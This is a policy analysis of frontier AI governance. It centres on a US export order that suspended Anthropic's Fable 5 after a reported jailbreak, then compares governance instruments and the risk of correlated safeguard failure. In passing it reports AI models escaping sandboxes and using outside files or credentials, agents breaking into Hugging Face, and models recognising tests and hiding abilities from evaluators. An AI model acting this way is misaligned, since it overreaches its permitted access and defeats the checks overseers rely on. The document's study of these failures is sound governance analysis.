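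Fable was on sale for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

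The government ordered Fable suspended for foreigners, but Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With such a check, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable available to Americans.

The US government used export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of such powers in this way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so its exact legal basis is unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but did not describe the specific concern.

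Anthropic's explanation is that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that the government had learned of their report. The company gave slightly different accounts of how serious this was. On 12 June it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but on 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

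Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted its product back, but other researchers with access to the report could try to reproduce the results, since most of these models were publicly available.

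A ban on foreigners was also an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same prompt. The government may have chosen export controls because they were the legal power it could use most quickly, though it has not said so.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This makes it less convincing that the government was punishing Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

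The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, on 26 June, for a group of US organisations that GovConWire describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The public could use Fable again on 1 July.

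### What the suspension changed

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government shut down a product over safeguards that its own testers thought were excellent, which is a little strange.

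Anthropic updates its classifiers regularly, so it would probably have dealt with the jailbreak eventually. But it considered the behaviour harmless and had little reason to annoy paying programmers over it. The order seems to be why it acted so quickly and accepted so many false alarms.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued existing work, but the company doesn't say which commitments are new.

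The dispute exposed another problem, which is that nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
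- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first of these if weaker models can do the same things. A government using this scale might have asked for a fix and left Fable running. But the scale is soft law written largely by companies that sell or host the models, and the Commerce Department has no duty to follow it.

### September to November: one model with two sets of safeguards

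Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The public gets Fable, while vetted people and organisations can get Mythos, with fewer restrictions on biology or cybersecurity. The company's business customers can also use Mythos indirectly, through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches.

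Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, the government had pulled Fable 5 from foreign users after Amazon reported that it could find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed this closely related task by default, and the government did not issue a second export order. Fable still blocks writing exploits, so the government may have been more worried about the exploit in Amazon's report than about finding vulnerabilities. Or officials may have accepted Anthropic's argument that every good model can find bugs.

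Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1, and that the company considers the safeguards just as robust. Customers had complained about false alarms from the start, which is enough to explain the change.

These safeguards deal mostly with what users ask for, so they are less useful against what the model does on its own. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the hacking incidents that came to light over the summer.

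For the 5.2 release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The share in which the model used files or credentials from outside fell sharply:

| Model | Scenarios with use of outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, but both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real behaviour harder to predict.

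AISI, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the 5.2 model before release. None of them could block the release, and there is no public evidence that their results changed it. Anthropic already used outside testers before the order, so it would probably have invited them anyway.

### Where the other instruments were

Statutes on frontier AI played a minor role. According to the 5.1 system card, Anthropic's outside testing is part of a compliance framework written to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. California's law requires some of the disclosures in system cards, but Anthropic was publishing the cards before the law took effect. The European Commission asked the company about its hacking incidents in October, but that inquiry has not led to any announced restriction on a Mythos or Fable model.

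The UN's scientific panel had no say in the case. It published its first report on 1 July, the day Fable came back. Development funds had even less to do with the case, because Anthropic raises its own money and did not need a grant to train Mythos. A fund could have paid for a poorer country's hospitals or power companies to join the defensive work, but no such project is known.

| Instrument | Action | Observed effect | Gap |
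|---|---|---|---|
| Technical architecture | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, then sold one model with two sets of safeguards | Vetted users got the strongest hacking abilities; the public got Fable | Anthropic sets the limits, and they don't bind its rivals |
| Government testing | AISI measured hacking abilities; CAISI tested Fable's safeguards | Independent evidence of what Mythos could do | The testers could not block a release |
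| Executive order | Trump created a voluntary review | None visible on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The framework was unfinished when they launched |
| Procurement | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic | Lost defence business, while the NSA used Mythos | The exclusion did not bind the whole government in practice |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals | Everyone lost Fable for over two weeks; Anthropic added a stricter classifier | The order is secret, and nationality had little to do with the jailbreak |
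| State and EU law | Required disclosure and risk management; the Commission asked questions | Anthropic wrote a compliance framework | No known effect on who could use the models |
| Advisory panel | No known action on these models | None known | It can only advise |
| Development funds | No known action on these models | None known | Anthropic did not need their money |

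## Why does no single instrument control frontier AI?

Anthropic, the Commerce Department and the White House each affected who could use the Mythos models, but none settled the matter for long. They may have used their instruments badly. A more general argument is that controlling frontier AI takes several powers, and no single instrument provides all of them.

Almost any policy has some influence, so it helps to define control. Rosenbacke and colleagues define institutional control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the system while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Technical control is the practical ability to monitor or stop the system. An emergency switch provides technical control, but it gives little protection if the only person allowed to press it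 hears about the problem a week late.

### Five requirements for control

The argument has six premises:

1. Whoever controls frontier AI needs authority over the developer.
2. They need enough knowledge of the model to see when to use that authority.
3. They need reach across borders, or a developer abroad can build what they have stopped.
4. They need speed, because models change within months.
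5. They need durability, or the next government or chief executive can undo their work.
6. No existing instrument provides all five.

If these are true, no single instrument controls frontier AI. But some of the premises are stronger than others.

The need for authority is the easiest to defend. The White House only had to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but OpenAI knew the government could use export controls.

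A government needs knowledge to stop the right model at the right time. This need is less obvious because a government can ban a model it doesn't understand, and the Commerce Department may have done roughly that with Fable 5. Even developers can lack this knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

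How much foreign help a government needs to control frontier AI depends on how far ahead its own companies are. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. The United States could therefore control the most advanced systems without foreign help for a few months, but not for several years.

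Rules that can be made quickly are often easy to undo. Biden created a reporting duty by executive order, and Trump ended it the same way. International agreements last longer but can take years to negotiate. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut.

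The sixth premise is about the instruments that exist now. These ratings are rough judgements from the cases so far:

| Instrument | Authority over the developer | Knowledge of the model | Reach across borders | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Procurement | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Technical architecture | Weak, because the developer holds it | Strong | Partial | Strong | Weak |
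| Advisory panel | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Development fund | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| US export controls | Strong over American companies | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| EU AI Act | Strong in its own market | Strong on paper | Partial | Weak | Strong |

Congress could create a better instrument by passing a licensing law that required testing and let an agency suspend a model overnight. Such a law would provide authority, knowledge, speed and durability, and would lack only reach. The argument therefore shows that nobody controls frontier AI now, but not that nobody could.

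Control may also be too high a standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against seeking or expecting absolute control over all AI development. A rule that makes disasters much rarer is worth having even if some developer escapes it.

### Does one instrument dominate anyway?

An instrument could lack one of the five and still matter so much that the other instruments hardly count. People make this claim about chips and code, the American presidency, European law and the companies themselves.

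There is a good case for using chips and code to control frontier AI, because they can prevent what a law can only forbid. Cihon and colleagues note that the supply of computing power is highly concentrated and that rules on it would affect almost every use of AI.

But chip controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, excluding earlier experiments, to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. It used the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. A cluster of 2,000 such chips could do that much work in about 58 days. By 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, frontier development in China had spread to Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. The effects of chips and code also depend on people's decisions. Export licensing determines who gets the chips, and OpenAI's managers determine what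 Astra refuses.

The argument that the American presidency controls frontier AI rests on its security powers. Most leading developers are American, and in June the Commerce Department removed a product from the world market with one letter. No other government has done anything similar. If officials can do this whenever they like, the voluntary frameworks may be little more than a courtesy.

However, the department restored the product within 18 days, and it never controlled the open-weight models that could reportedly find the same flaws. The courts have also disagreed about how far the Pentagon may go against Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments depend on the companies they regulate, for their own operations and sometimes for investments and taxes. The NSA, for example, wanted Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, was excluding the company.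 The president can stop an American company for a while, but forcing it to build what he wants is much harder, and he has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, China.

According to the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect", European law sets the world's standard because companies want to sell in Europe and one product is cheaper to maintain than two, so they follow European rules everywhere. The AI Act fits this theory fairly well, since it carries large fines and many leading developers have signed the accompanying code of practice.

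But China has now proposed a competing approach. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 international AI bodies and agreements from public documents. The AI Act had the most complete machinery, scoring 5 out of 5, and leaned furthest towards rights and safety. China's proposed organization scored only 1 for machinery and leaned towards sovereignty and development. It would be open to any state without a test of its values. Guey and colleagues call it a second "pole" in AI governance.

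The scale somewhat exaggerates the lean towards development because it adds three development principles and subtracts only two for rights and safety, so a document that stressed all five equally would score +1 instead of zero. China's organization was also scored on its stated plans, before it had started work. Still, a government that wants AI training and computers has a reason to join China's organization that the AI Act doesn't offer. European law affects what companies sell in Europe, and perhaps elsewhere if they sell a single version everywhere, but it doesn't bind a developer that stays out of the European market.

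The case for the companies is probably the best of the four. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a few firms make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) describes "frontier-provider sovereignty", the view that developers should have unusually strong power over release because they see new abilities and dangers first. The paper contrasts this with governance by the organisations that deploy the models. A bank that connects an AI agent to its payments system, for example, decides whether the agent may send money without a clerk's approval. OpenAI can make its model cautious but doesn't know which payments are normal for the bank.

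Each laboratory can slow its own work but not its rivals', as Rosenbacke and colleagues stress. A laboratory that stops alone may lose years of work without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. The same researchers cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale limit even a chief executive's freedom to pause. Companies usually decide first, but they don't always have the final say, because states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, as Chesterman notes.

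### Regime complexes

The idea of a regime complex comes from *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004), which examines why plant genes, which anyone could use freely for most of history, became the property of states and companies during the twentieth century. The international rules behind this change came from five overlapping sources rather than a single treaty: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a convention on biodiversity. None of the five outranked the others.

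Raustiala and Victor expected four things to happen in such a system, and AI governance has examples of all of them:

- **Old rules shape new ones.** California's law reuses the computing threshold from Biden's revoked order.
- **People look for the friendliest forum.** Developers who dislike state laws ask Congress for a national one.
- **Rules conflict where they meet.** Two courts reached opposite results on Anthropic under two similar statutes.
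- **Officials settle the details in practice.** The AI Act left much of the detail on safety testing to a code that companies helped to write.

These examples fit the theory but don't prove it, since lawyers argue about overlapping rules in any busy field. The theory was also developed mainly for treaties between states. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that AI governance fits the description of a regime complex and asks how companies' role in it differs from their role elsewhere. The answer matters because seed companies lobbied governments for property rules, while AI developers also write many of the working rules themselves.

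*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a different objection. It accepts that commercial AI has a regime complex but denies that there is one for the strategic race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It argues that rival states lack shared norms, openness about their abilities and ways to verify promises. This is a serious point about military secrets, but the same model can be both a commercial product and a strategic asset, as when Mozilla and the NSA both used Mythos, so rules for one affect the other. Rivals can also create new ways to verify promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

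Keohane and Victor (2010) argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that a regime complex can be better than any comprehensive treaty governments would actually sign, because different countries can accept different commitments and one part can change without reopening the rest. They also warn against institutional monopolies. Kazakhstan, for example, spent more than a decade trying to join the group of countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could trade carbon credits, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

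*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* does not claim that several institutions are better than one good institution. In a lecture with the same title, Keohane (2010) advised people to "make the best of a bad situation". A fragmented system can produce deadlock, or a race in which each forum weakens its rules to attract participants.

Keohane and Victor propose six tests for a regime complex: whether its parts support one another, whether anyone can hold its members to account, whether it works, whether its rules are clear, whether it is politically stable, and whether its rules match the science and can change with it. American frontier policy does badly on clarity because the main testing threshold is classified, and on accountability because the framework is secret, and it is not very stable. The EU's Act and code do better on all three, but Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the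 Act still depends on unfinished technical standards and that the EU has already revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems.

### Polycentric governance

The political economist Elinor Ostrom is the scholar most associated with polycentric governance, in which many centres make their own rules while adjusting to one another. *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture, drew on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world. These studies challenged the assumption that governments always protect shared resources better than the people who use them. In experiments, just letting people talk to one another reduced overuse.

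Writers on AI have borrowed Ostrom's conclusions. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) claims that several rule-makers can find locally suitable rules faster than one can, and are harder for one interest to capture. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that overlapping authorities make a system more resilient. These benefits are plausible, but neither paper offers evidence from AI comparable to Ostrom's evidence from forests.

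Frontier AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped Ostrom's villagers. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that lasting arrangements usually had monitors who were users themselves or answered to them. A farmer can see whether a neighbour has taken too much water, but Anthropic can't see OpenAI's training runs, and neither can most governments. The developers' agreement in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies might help if the evaluators can share their findings with others.

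### Should one global body take over?

Cihon and colleagues use the history of other treaties to compare a single world institution for AI with many smaller ones. A central body can be powerful. The WTO, for example, became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Taking part in a single institution also costs less, which matters to poor countries and charities that can't send experts to many separate meetings.

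Separate institutions can also work against each other. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement for gases that do more damage to ozone. But hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to amend the treaty to cover them. Something similar could happen if one agency promoted open-weight models to spread AI's benefits while another relied on keeping weights private.

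Central institutions, however, are slow to create and can be hard to change. A treaty with strict rules will put off the powerful states that most need to join, while a treaty that every state joins may require very little of them. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and they recommend watching whether existing institutions coordinate before trying to replace them.

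Their advice to watch developments was sensible in 2020, but six years is a long time to follow it. Matthijs Maas, one of the three, returned to the subject in a 600-page book in 2025, which Chesterman's essay reviews. Chesterman thinks Maas is too hopeful about fragmentation and too vague about who should act, noting that the word "we" appears more than 400 times. He argues that the people who hold power may have little reason to use it for a common purpose, and that major international institutions usually follow a crisis. He worked on the UN report that proposed the AI panel, so he isn't a neutral observer of global institutions. But he is right to ask who "we" are, because a better-designed institution wouldn't help much if Washington, Beijing and the main developers declined to use it.

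### Forum shopping, duplicated duties and gaps

Fragmentation lets states and companies choose the forum that suits them. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN trade body that favoured poorer countries, first to a specialist agency and later to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues also suspected AI firms of choosing forums, since leading companies had joined an OECD expert group but seemed to give UN meetings less priority.

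The weaker side can also use forum shopping. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN process and got a treaty elsewhere, and Anthropic went to court when it could not persuade the Pentagon. Forum shopping is therefore not always bad, although it usually favours the side that can spend the most on lawyers.

Overlapping rules can also make companies do the same work several times. From January 2027, one serious safety incident could require separate reports to New York, California and the European Commission, and perhaps a notice to a federal customer. A large developer can manage this, but directly conflicting duties are harder. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how companies manage the digital identities of AI systems, finds that no body above the company resolves such conflicts between jurisdictions. Regulators also duplicate work, since each needs its own machine learning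 experts, who are scarce.

Even with this overlap, the rules leave gaps. One is an unreleased model in a developer's own tests, since the American review is voluntary and the EU's Act may not apply. OpenAI's agents were in such a test when they broke into Hugging Face. For Chesterman, the most serious gap is the lack of agreed limits on AI that nobody could contain.

### When several safeguards fail together

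Supporters of fragmented governance often say that it is safer because one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* quotes the classic argument that relying on a single set of rules exposes everyone to "total institutional failure". Cihon and colleagues note that a decentralised system would fail as badly as a central one only if all its institutions failed at once. This is more likely if they can fail for the same reasons.

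Here is an invented example. A company wants to release a model with a dangerous hacking ability. Four groups check it: the company's safety team, a government testing centre, an outside auditor and a large customer. Each check misses the danger 30% of the time. If the four are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more likely, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0081, or 0.81%

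That is about one time in 123. Suppose that in 10% of cases the model detects the test and hides the ability from everybody. Each check still fails 30% of the time overall, but 10 of those 30 percentage points come from this shared cause.

1. In the 10% of cases where the model hides the ability, all four checks fail.
2. In the other 90%, each check fails with a probability *p* that keeps its total at 30%. So 0.10 + 0.90*p* = 0.30, which makes *p* about 0.222.
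3. In those cases, all four fail by coincidence with a probability of 0.222 to the power of four, or about 0.0024.
4. The total is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.0024), which is about 0.102, or 10.2%.

The danger now gets through about one time in ten, more than twelve times as often as before, although no individual check has become worse. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI governance, but shared causes of failure are easy to find.

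Several instruments can fail for the same reason. The UN panel, the European Commission and government buyers all rely heavily on what developers disclose, so one incomplete report can mislead them all. Models that recognise tests are another shared weakness, and Anthropic has said that its latest models suspect testing more often. A US president can loosen chip controls, revoke an executive order and change what agencies buy, so these instruments are less independent than they look. The most drastic example is the release or theft of a model's weights, which would defeat most of its safeguards at once.

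Adding another safeguard does little when all of them can fail for the same reason. In the invented example, a fifth check with the same weakness would lower the joint failure rate only from 10.2% to about 10.05%. Halving the probability of the shared cause to 5% would lower it to about 5.5%, even if each of the original four checks still failed 30% of the time. A testing centre might reduce the shared cause by writing its own secret tests, or by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers. An auditor could inspect the developer's logs directly instead of relying on the company's summary.
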